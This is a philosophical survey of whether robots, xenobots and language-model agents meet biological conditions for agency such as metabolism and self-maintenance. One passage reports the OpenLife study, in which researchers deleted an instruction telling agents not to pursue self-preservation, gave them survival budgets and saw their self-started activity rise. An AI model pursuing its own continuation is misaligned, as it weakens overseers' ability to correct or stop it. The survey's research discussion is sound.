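Roboticists in Bristol have built robots that get their energy from food. Their EcoBots carry microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode, producing a current. The earliest robots of this type needed refined sugar, but EcoBot-II could run on dead flies. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) fitted it with eight fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge and put one fly in each.

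Each fuel cell produced only about 20 microwatts, so the robot's circuits stored charge until it reached a threshold. The robot then used the charge to move about two centimetres towards a light, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio. Melhuish and colleagues say that it repeated this about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but their totals for the long runs imply a much slower average of about 150 moves in 11 days, covering about two metres. The robot used roughly 9.5 of the 701 joules in the eight flies.

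EcoBot-III did more for itself than its predecessor, which needed people to put in flies, top up the water and moisten the electrodes with artificial seawater. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues designed EcoBot-III to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste (*EcoBot-III*, 2010). It had 48 fuel cells in two tiers, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*. It ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that it used only one per cent of the chemical energy in its food. A later review, *Microbial fuel cells*, calls it the first self-sustainable robot. That fairly describes its energy supply but not its body, which people had to repair.

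The team had already called EcoBot-II "an artificial agent with a natural metabolism" in the title of a paper (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, 2005). The natural metabolism is that of the bacteria, which use some of the food to rebuild themselves. *Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* objects that a fuel cell is far from equivalent to an organism's metabolism because it does not extend through the robot's structure. This is a good objection, because living cells throughout an animal's body use food to renew themselves, while an EcoBot's wheels and frame get nothing from the flies except electricity to move with.

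Ieropoulos and Melhuish (2018) explain in *Energy and metabolism* that the machine stops if its bacteria stop producing energy, and that the bacteria rely on the machine for food and waste removal. Aphids and *Buchnera* bacteria have a similar partnership, but *Buchnera* supplies amino acids that become part of the aphid's body, while the robot's bacteria supply only power. EcoBot-III therefore metabolises in Boden's second sense, because it uses its own energy supply for behaviour. Only its bacteria metabolise in the third sense, because they build and maintain their own bodies.

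An energy supply of this kind can still shape what a robot does. Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, simulated a robot and its microbial fuel cells, and evolved controllers for a task with two resources. The robots developed states resembling motivation. They also learned to anticipate by panning and tilting the camera, which *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes as a simple form of active vision. When the experimenters changed the energy limits, the robots anticipated less well, even if the new limits were much easier.

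This is good evidence that the robots' behaviour had adapted to a particular energy supply, but weak evidence that their norms came from that supply, because a controller that evolves under any fixed condition may do badly when the condition changes. A robot that had evolved to walk on carpet might also have trouble on a smoother floor, but that wouldn't show that its goals came from the carpet.

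### Robots with vulnerable bodies

A body needs more than energy, but *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that few studies give robots other needs, such as keeping an engine intact or at a good temperature. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio went further and proposed making robots easier to damage. Engineers normally protect machines with hard, durable materials, but Man and Damasio wanted soft bodies full of sensors, so that a robot could detect threats to its condition and act to stay within safe limits. They thought that a robot with something at stake might acquire goals of its own and an equivalent of feelings.

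The proposal addresses the problem of the robot in the cupboard, which loses nothing by staying idle. Engineers have since built parts of it. In 2022 Hedan Bai and colleagues at Cornell University made a soft four-legged robot with light-carrying sensors that detected cuts. Its material closed each cut in about a minute, and the robot could change its gait when damaged. In the same year Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested the idea in software, using a neural network whose classification of images altered its ability to learn. Under some conditions it adapted better than an ordinary network when the categories changed.

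Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways to make machines regulate internal variables such as energy, heat and strain on their motors. One way is to subtract a penalty from the machine's reward when a variable leaves its preferred range:

r = r_task − λ c_H(v)

Here r_task is the reward for the task, v is the internal variables, c_H is the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may stop success at the task from compensating for severe internal instability. However, a large enough reward still outweighs the penalty unless the designer makes λ large too. Candia-Rivera also accepts that artificial systems have no existential concern and that designers impose their objectives from outside.

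These limits depend partly on the robot's physical makeup, so a designer can get them wrong, for example by setting a limit of 200 degrees for a motor that burns out at 120. A vulnerable robot therefore has a somewhat better claim to norms of its own than the charging robot, which survives a flat battery undamaged. But many things must meet certain conditions to survive. Egbert's example is a rock, which must stay below its melting point to remain a rock. Unlike the rock, the robot acts to avoid the danger, but its activity does not produce the motor it protects. Even in the Cornell robot, the cut closes because of the material's chemistry, and the robot adds nothing to its body.

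### Robots that take up parts

Some robots do add to their bodies. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built robots from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, has its own motors and batteries, and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at the ends let it join other bars at many different angles. Wyder and colleagues say that a process counts as robot metabolism only if it meets two conditions:

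- The robot must grow without physical help from any outside system, except other robots made of the same components.
- It must receive nothing from outside except energy and material, with the material in the form of robots or robot parts.

In the main demonstration, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat shape like a diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster on a ten-degree slope. In another demonstration, the robot took hold of a replacement link, dropped a "dead" one and went on walking with the new one.

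In all of these physical experiments, however, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, by sending individual commands or starting preprogrammed movements. The links had no sensors for their surroundings. Folding the first tetrahedron was so difficult that the researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned to do it. Columbia Engineering quotes Wyder as saying that truly autonomous robots must both "think for themselves" and physically sustain themselves, but these robots depended on an operator for both.

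Wyder and colleagues also simulated links that moved at random. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, 44.3 per cent produced the diamond with a tail, but none produced a tetrahedron. They infer that more runs would have produced one, and that the links could "grow" on their own, even by moving randomly. They base this inference partly on the operator's success at the sixth attempt after the last change to the course, which is poor evidence about random movement because the operator had been practising.

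A more basic limitation is that the robots cannot make links. *Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes machines that assemble copies of themselves from supplied parts from systems that continuously make their own parts. Every Truss Link contains a microcontroller and two motors made in a factory, and a robot that ran out of links could not make more from raw metal and plastic.

Wyder and colleagues compare their links to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms make proteins. Organisms do take in some ready-made parts, including the amino acids that people cannot make themselves. But a cell has to join amino acids into the enzymes that help to build the rest of it, whereas a Truss Link can already move and grip before it joins a robot. Adding a link is therefore more like receiving a transplanted limb than digesting food. If self-production is a matter of degree, these robots rank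 above the charging robot but far below an aphid.

### Machines made of living cells

Xenobots are tiny machines made from the cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The first ones, from 2020, had computer-designed shapes and crept along on pulsing heart muscle. Later ones swam with cilia. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues let genetically unmodified stem cells from early frog embryos stick together in a salt solution. Over five days the clumps developed into balls of about 3,000 cells with beating cilia on the outside.

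They then put 12 of the balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls, which made further piles when the researchers moved them to a fresh dish of loose cells. Four of the five trials produced only one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. The offspring got smaller each generation until they could no longer swim. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, so the parents' movement was needed to produce them.

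An evolutionary program searched simulated shapes for those that would keep replication going longer. It often arrived at a C shape, which gathered cells in its mouth. When the researchers sculpted real xenobots into this shape, the average rose from 1.2 generations to three, with a maximum of four. The offspring were still ordinary balls because they inherited the cells but not the design.

The xenobots swim, develop and repair themselves without an operator. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that within 15 minutes they closed cuts that went halfway through their bodies. *Wetware network-based AI* attributes their behaviour to processes in the cells rather than to a control program. But people supply the loose cells, change the liquid and separate the generations. Blackiston also told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, that the researchers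 set the starting conditions for replication.

*Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes similar swimming machines that formed from adult human windpipe cells instead of embryonic frog cells. The donors' cells had spent four to eight decades in a flat tissue, and the researchers neither altered the cells' genes nor gave them a scaffold to grow on.

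It is debatable how much of a xenobot people have designed. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* emphasises that the same frog genome can produce a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. Even the researchers disagree about the word. In *Biological Robots*, Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism, Michael Levin calls it a kind of proto-organism, and Blackiston avoids the term. Still, no frog would have produced a C-shaped swimmer that gathers cells in its mouth, so at least some xenobots are artificial in a reasonable sense. They also metabolise in all three of Boden's senses, so an argument against agency in machines without metabolism does not automatically apply to everything people make.

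Xenobots also challenge a sharp division between organisms and machines. Tamborini (2024), in *Exploring the Transition*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who defends such a division and writes that living beings "tear themselves away" from the conditions of their origin and then develop autonomously. Tamborini objects that Fuchs views robots too narrowly, because Fuchs relies on Sophia, a humanoid robot whose main purpose is to attract media attention, and overlooks robots whose behaviour emerges without detailed instructions. By Fuchs's own description, a xenobot seems to belong with the organisms, since people arrange its cells and it then develops in ways they do not control.

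Whether xenobots are agents is much less clear. They live for 10 to 14 days on energy stores from the egg, then shed cells and fall apart. Swimming uses up some of those stores and does not bring them food. They make offspring as a side effect of bumping into loose cells. Closing a cut helps a xenobot survive, but it is mainly an internal change, like the lactose switch in *E. coli*. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a better example of what defenders of bio-agency mean by an agent, even though it is a single cell.

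### How the built systems compare

The table rates the systems on Boden's three senses of metabolism and on Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions for agency. A bodily need does not satisfy the normativity condition unless the system's behaviour responds to it.

| System | First sense: depends on energy | Second sense: has its own supply | Third sense: builds its body | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
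|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil droplet of 2007 | Yes, for its movement | Yes, a fixed load of fuel | No, the oil lasts without the reaction | Weak: the oil holds together passively | Weak: its reaction drives it, but nothing separate regulates the reaction | Weak: it moves to where its fuel runs out sooner |
| Swimming minimal cell | Yes | Yes, from nutrients | Yes | Yes, it makes its own membrane | Partial: it swims but does not steer by its needs | Not shown for its swimming |
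| EcoBot-III | Yes | Yes, from food | No, only its bacteria do | No, people assembled it | Yes, its circuits drive its motors | No, designers chose its tasks |
| Lowe and colleagues' robot | Yes, as a running program | Simulated only | No | No, programmers defined it | Simulated only | No, experimenters chose the task |
| Soft robot that heals cuts | Yes | Only if it carries its power source | No, cuts close but it makes no new material | No, people made its body | Yes, it changes its gait | Weak: it responds to damage, but to standards that engineers set |
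| Truss Link robot | Yes | Yes, batteries in each link | Partial: it adds links but cannot make them | Partial: it can rejoin its parts with an operator's help | No, an operator controlled it | No, the operator decided what to do |
| Xenobot | Yes | Yes, stores from the egg | Yes, its cells renew themselves | Yes, its cells join up and close wounds | Partial: its cilia drive it, but there is little evidence of steering | Not shown for its swimming |

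No system in the table clearly meets all three conditions for agency. The systems that build their own bodies do not adjust their behaviour to their needs, and the ones with the best control did not make their own bodies. This pattern may reflect how early the work is rather than show that agency requires metabolism. Melhuish and colleagues hoped for robots that would keep their internal state stable through feedback and behaviour, but EcoBot-II could not yet catch its own food or remove its own waste. The xenobot researchers concentrated on shape and replication.

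### Whether a self-building robot would refute the claim

Suppose engineers built a robot that collected ore and scrap, made its own motors and circuits, and replaced them as they wore out. If it also adjusted its behavior to the condition of its body, there would be a strong case for calling it an agent. It would refute the claim that no robot can be an agent. Such a robot, which would have no organism among its ancestors, would also be a serious counterexample to Soto and Sonnenschein's suggestion that agency is inseparable from DNA, proteins and membranes.

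But the robot would use energy and matter to build and maintain its own body, which is metabolism in the third sense. It therefore would not refute the strong conclusion, which says only that a robot without metabolism cannot be an agent. A counterexample would have to be an agent that does not build its own body. The best candidate would be a robot with a vulnerable body and self-sustaining habits, stored in physical connections that decay unless the robot's behaviour renews them.

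Experiments could test whether such a robot detects that a habit is fading, whether it acts to save the habit, and whether it still does so in situations nobody planned for. Engineers could also build two robots with the same controller, one that repairs itself and one that technicians service. If the self-repairing robot coped better with unfamiliar damage, self-production would help explain its behaviour. If the two behaved alike in every test, defenders of the metabolic requirement would have to say that only one was an agent, despite their identical behaviour in the tests. That would be uncomfortable for them but not contradictory, since they think agency depends on where a system's norms come from.

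A defender might instead say that the network of habits does metabolise, because it maintains itself. This would make the claim much harder to refute, but only by loosening the meaning of "metabolise". Boden's third sense of metabolism concerns a body made of matter. In the looser sense, a robot with an ordinary metal body could metabolise, which the strong conclusion was supposed to rule out.

Defenders of bio-agency could also disagree about the self-building robot. Its parts might be so durable that someone could switch it off for a month without harming it. It would then metabolise in the third sense whenever it was running, but it would not be precarious in the way a cell is. Jonas, and Froese and Ziemke, value metabolism because an organism must keep acting to exist. If they are right, the durable robot still has little at stake, and building its own body is not enough to give it norms.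 If building its own body is enough, precariousness matters less than they believe, and we need a different explanation for why the robot in the cupboard is not an agent.

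## Whether software agents meet the biological conditions

Some of the most capable artificial systems have no body. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers turn one into what they call an agent by running it repeatedly and giving it tools such as a web browser and a programming console. By late 2026 these agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, with little supervision. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, still classify such work as sophisticated automation, because people set the tasks and judge the results. The agents also do nothing to build or repair the computers they run on, so they are a clearer example of capable behaviour without self-maintenance than any robot or droplet.

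### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) tested language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Like the 2009 definition, their test does not require metabolism. They concluded that a model such as ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

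To be an individual, a system must produce or at least sustain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system would be in the case of a language model. It might be the text the model is processing, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which stays the same whether or not any processing takes place. They also point out that a model's activity leaves no trace in the network. They compare the model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs.

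Software agents in 2026 often have persistent memory in the form of files about what they have done, which they reread later, so what they do today can affect what they do next week. This weakens the point about traces but probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the files stay on the disk whether or not the agent does anything, and people maintain the disk.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models don't meet the normativity condition, because nothing in a model will decay if it fails to act and engineers chose the measure of error that shaped it. They add that a model can find mistakes in its own answer when someone asks, but never notices them unprompted. This is no longer true, since models that reason in steps often correct themselves midway, and coding agents run tests and fix what fails. But a coding agent that repairs a failing program is applying its user's standard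 and would lose nothing if the program went on failing, so the conclusion about normativity still holds.

Of Barandiaran and Almendros's verdicts, the one on asymmetry fits present-day agents least well. They describe a model that waits for a prompt and then rolls "downhill" towards an output, though they concede that a model that reads its own output can partly reshape the slope, especially if it has memory and tools. A present-day agent decides which pages to open, which files to change and sometimes when to wake up next. It thereby changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other, as the 2009 definition requires. A person usually starts the agent, but children also owe their start to their parents and still act. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that real actions must follow norms that the agent generated itself. That requirement is fair, but it repeats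 the normativity condition and gives no separate reason to say that the agent fails on asymmetry.

Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. On their view, an automaton carries out operations whose purpose somebody else defines, whereas an agent defines its own actions. The model's output looks purposeful because the model learned from text by people who had purposes. This description fits a chatbot well but is less natural for a system that spends a day tracking down a fault in a program, although somebody else still gave that system the purpose of finding the fault.

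### Six agents on a budget

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues tried to give language-model agents a stake in their own survival. They adopted a criterion from the literature on biological autonomy, under which a system has lifelike autonomy if its own activity contributes to its continued existence. They then built agents that had to pay for their own computation.

Each agent consists of a language model and other processes that sort the agent's memories, watch its surroundings and suggest things to do. Whenever the agent wakes, the model receives text files that describe who the agent is and how it should behave. The agent can rewrite these files, and so influence what it will be like when it next wakes. Every call to the model uses up part of a budget, and Masumori and colleagues count an empty budget as death. The agent's activity therefore maintains its memory and its description of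 itself, and the agent has to earn money to maintain the budget that keeps the model running.

Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. No agent earned enough to keep going before the starting balance of 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On the 85th day, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without being given a task.

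Part of the problem is that phone checks and tests for human users make it hard for software to open an account or sell anything online. But Masumori and colleagues also report that a model that is good at solving problems people give it is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that would help it persist. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can be good at tasks in practice without being good at maintaining itself. It comes from only one uncontrolled trial, however, and nobody knows how the same agents would have done if they could have traded freely.

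The agents' apparent wish to survive is also hard to interpret. The software they were built on included an instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and told the agent not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers deleted it and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. An agent that tries to persist because its instructions call it a living thing is following its designers' norm, much as it would be if they had told it to write code.

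They also measured how easily the agents could be told apart by their writing. Differences in what the agents wrote for themselves grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, but in conversation the agents continued to sound alike. The differences show that the agents developed distinct concerns, but not that they are individuals in Barandiaran's sense, which requires an agent to make itself a separate thing. An observer can sort texts into groups even if their writers have not done this.

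The agents' costs were real, since somebody has to pay for computing. But the researchers made the rule that an agent dies when its budget runs out, and a deposit could reverse that death, because the agent's files and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the network responds) would still exist. If sami had sold enough books to cover its costs, its activity would have helped to keep it running. It would then have met the OpenLife criterion and been a better candidate for agency than the charging robot. But if sales had later stopped, it would have been in the same position as the robot in the cupboard. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their agents have closure or autopoiesis.

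### A blockchain agent with a falling balance

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, August 2026) describes a much simpler agent that exists partly on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, not a language model. A fixed procedure calculates the weights from a secret key. Each time the network takes a step, its host computer must supply a proof that the weights still match the key, and the ledger rejects the step if they do not. Nobody without the key can substitute a different network and continue the same history.

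Suzuki then gave the agent an account and made each step cost 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of the ledger's currency. The balance after t steps was

B(t) = 12,000,000 − 10,000t

After 168 steps the agent had 10,320,000 lamports left. The ledger blocks any further step once the balance falls to 10,000,000, which would have happened after about 200 steps. Suzuki confirmed this by draining another agent's account, after which the ledger rejected that agent's next step.

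The agent doesn't cover its own costs, and nothing it does can raise its balance. The operator filled its account with test currency that has no value, paid the transaction fees and produced the proofs on an ordinary workstation. The program charges the agent only when it takes a step, so an agent that did nothing would keep its balance indefinitely, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart.

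Suzuki draws much the same conclusion about norms. An agent would have a norm of its own only if it produced the organisation whose survival sets the norm, and a stopping rule that someone else built in does not meet that condition. Suzuki claims individuality for the agent only in the limited sense that it is identifiable and persists under one key. The key solves a real problem, because software is easy to copy and it can be unclear which copy did what. But the agent's own activity did not make it distinct, since someone generated the key for it.

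Earning money would not require much intelligence. Suzuki mentions an earlier program on the Ethereum blockchain that paid for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles to people. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues more generally that machines could acquire the biological kind of agency while remaining quite stupid, as bacteria did. Hossaini thinks machines that gather their own energy and reproduce are a more likely danger than superintelligence, and recommends engineering standards to prevent them. Whether or not that is the right priority, machines could come to maintain themselves without the abilities that make language models impressive.

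### Reward and intrinsic norms

Engineers train many artificial systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Reward looks something like a norm, because the system can do better or worse by it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether the system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard comes from the system itself.

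They answer yes to the first. A thermostat registers only how far it is from its target now, but a reinforcement learner can judge an action by what the action leads to much later. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how this works in a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

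R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the charging robot gets a reward of 10 for docking and nothing for driving down the corridor to the charger. Once it has learned that docking is worth 10, the error for driving down the corridor, with γ at 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The robot therefore assigns a higher value to driving down the corridor.

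The robot learned that the corridor was valuable without being told, but an engineer chose the reward R. If she had rewarded it for blocking doorways, the same procedure would have taught it to block doorways. Rafiee and Sutton therefore answer no to the second question. They give the same answer for systems with "intrinsic motivation", which reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. These systems rely less on fixed external goals, but their norms still do not arise from their own organisation. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, intact hardware and learned competence as things it might maintain. The last is close to the proposal that habits could sustain themselves.

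Natural selection gave animals their appetites, so the external origin of a reinforcement learner's reward cannot be the whole objection to calling it an agent. The important difference is that an animal that consistently found the wrong things rewarding would starve, while a reinforcement learner that earns no reward can keep running for as long as someone leaves it switched on.

### Learning as a source of goals

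Low reward does have consequences inside the system, though. Dispositions that lead to it tend to disappear, and dispositions that lead to high reward tend to persist. Butlin thinks that this kind of history can give a system goals, whether or not the system maintains itself. The idea builds on a common view of biological functions, on which a heart is supposed to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped it. A heart has a function but is not an agent, so Butlin needs a further condition to explain when a whole system has goals. On his account, something is an agent if and only if:

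- it gives different outputs for different inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that involves learning; and
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

A program that learns to label photographs meets only the first condition, because labelling one picture a panda doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program that learns to play video games by reinforcement learning meets both. It can pass up points now to reach a position where more are available. Butlin still counts it as an agent after its engineers stop its learning, because its past learning explains what it does.

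In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text were agents, because their predictions during training had no effect on what they read next. That reason does not apply to many later models. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how companies now use reinforcement learning to train models on whole chains of reasoning, where each step becomes part of the input to the next. These models appear to meet both of Butlin's conditions. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a related ability, modelling the outcomes of one's possible actions, as the essence of both natural and artificial agency.

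*E. coli* seems to fail these functional tests, because it swims towards sugar as a result of natural selection rather than learning, and it does not model the results of swimming elsewhere. A good coding agent passes them. The biological theory counts *E. coli* as an agent but not the coding agent. Since the functional and biological accounts each exclude the other's clearest example, it is likely that they describe different properties and that "agent" has come to refer to both.

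Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids having to choose a single test by treating agency as a matter of five dimensions. None of them requires self-maintenance. Applied to a bacterium and to a language-model agent of late 2026, they give roughly these results:

| Dimension | What it involves | Swimming bacterium | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances | Minimal | High: it works around obstacles to a goal |
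| Autonomy | Starting one's own behaviour and relying on learning | Starts itself but learns little | Learned a great deal, but starts on request or on a timer |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Yes, on a tiny scale | Yes in software, but rarely in the physical world |
| Planning | Learned pursuit of means to later ends | None | High: it carries out long tasks |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | None | Disputed |

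Dung rated ChatGPT low on autonomy and efficacy because it waited for prompts and produced only text. Since then, timers have let such systems act without a prompt, and tools have let them do more than produce text. The table is more informative than a yes or no, but a defender of bio-agency will say that it omits the most important dimension, whether the system has any goals of its own.

On Butlin's functional account, a system trained merely to copy a reinforcement learner is not an agent, because its own learning was not guided by instrumental value. Companies often train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. The large model could then be an agent and the small one not, even if they did the same work in the same way. This is an awkward consequence because it makes agency depend, as the metabolic requirement does, on something that present behaviour does not reveal.

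In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses the example of an octopus's arm to argue against functional accounts of agency. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm responds to its surroundings, moves without detailed instructions from the brain and adjusts its movements, so it meets the conditions for agency that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. Yet its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca thinks that AI systems similarly make sense only in relation to the people who use them, and calls them "responsive and contested scaffolds".

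This is a good argument against any account on which responsiveness, independence and adaptability are enough for agency. It is less effective against Butlin, who requires a history that gives goals to the whole system. An arm also grows as part of an octopus, whereas software is not part of its user's body. And an employee who spends all day on her company's goals is still an agent. Figà-Talamanca also considers a self-driving car that refuels when it runs low, and replies that its software preserves the car and not itself, but a brain also preserves itself only by keeping a body fed.

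### Moral agents that nobody could wrong

Formosa and colleagues question the common assumption that a real agent would deserve moral concern, but they also deny that any current AI system is a genuine agent. One of their reasons, that language models cannot adapt to new situations, has become much weaker since software agents gained memory and tools. Their other main reason, that people set the systems' objectives, still applies. They compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed the values imposed on them, and add that the systems cannot critically revise their values.

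They are more open about the future, arguing that since bacteria pursue goals without being conscious, an artificial system might do so too. They then distinguish moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do, from moral patients, to whom others owe moral concern. A bear that steals food from campers is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and Floridi and Sanders called the idea of an exception "utterly unrealistic".

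Formosa and colleagues think that a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. A toaster with a light that warns people not to touch it does not deliberate about burns, because its designer did that. But a far more advanced system might recognise the moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations, weigh them and decide what to do, without being conscious. It might then count as a moral agent in a limited sense. If being a moral patient requires conscious awareness that one's interests are being met or frustrated, the system would not be one, and nobody would owe it anything for its own sake.

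Both steps can be disputed. Many philosophers think that moral deliberation requires consciousness, and Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about moral patients needs more defence, partly because some people think we have duties to ecosystems. Butlin writes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably sufficient for being a moral patient and may be necessary. Metabolism does not seem to be sufficient for being one. According to the theory of bio-agency, a bacterium has norms of its own, but hardly anyone thinks that taking an antibiotic wrongs the bacteria it kills.
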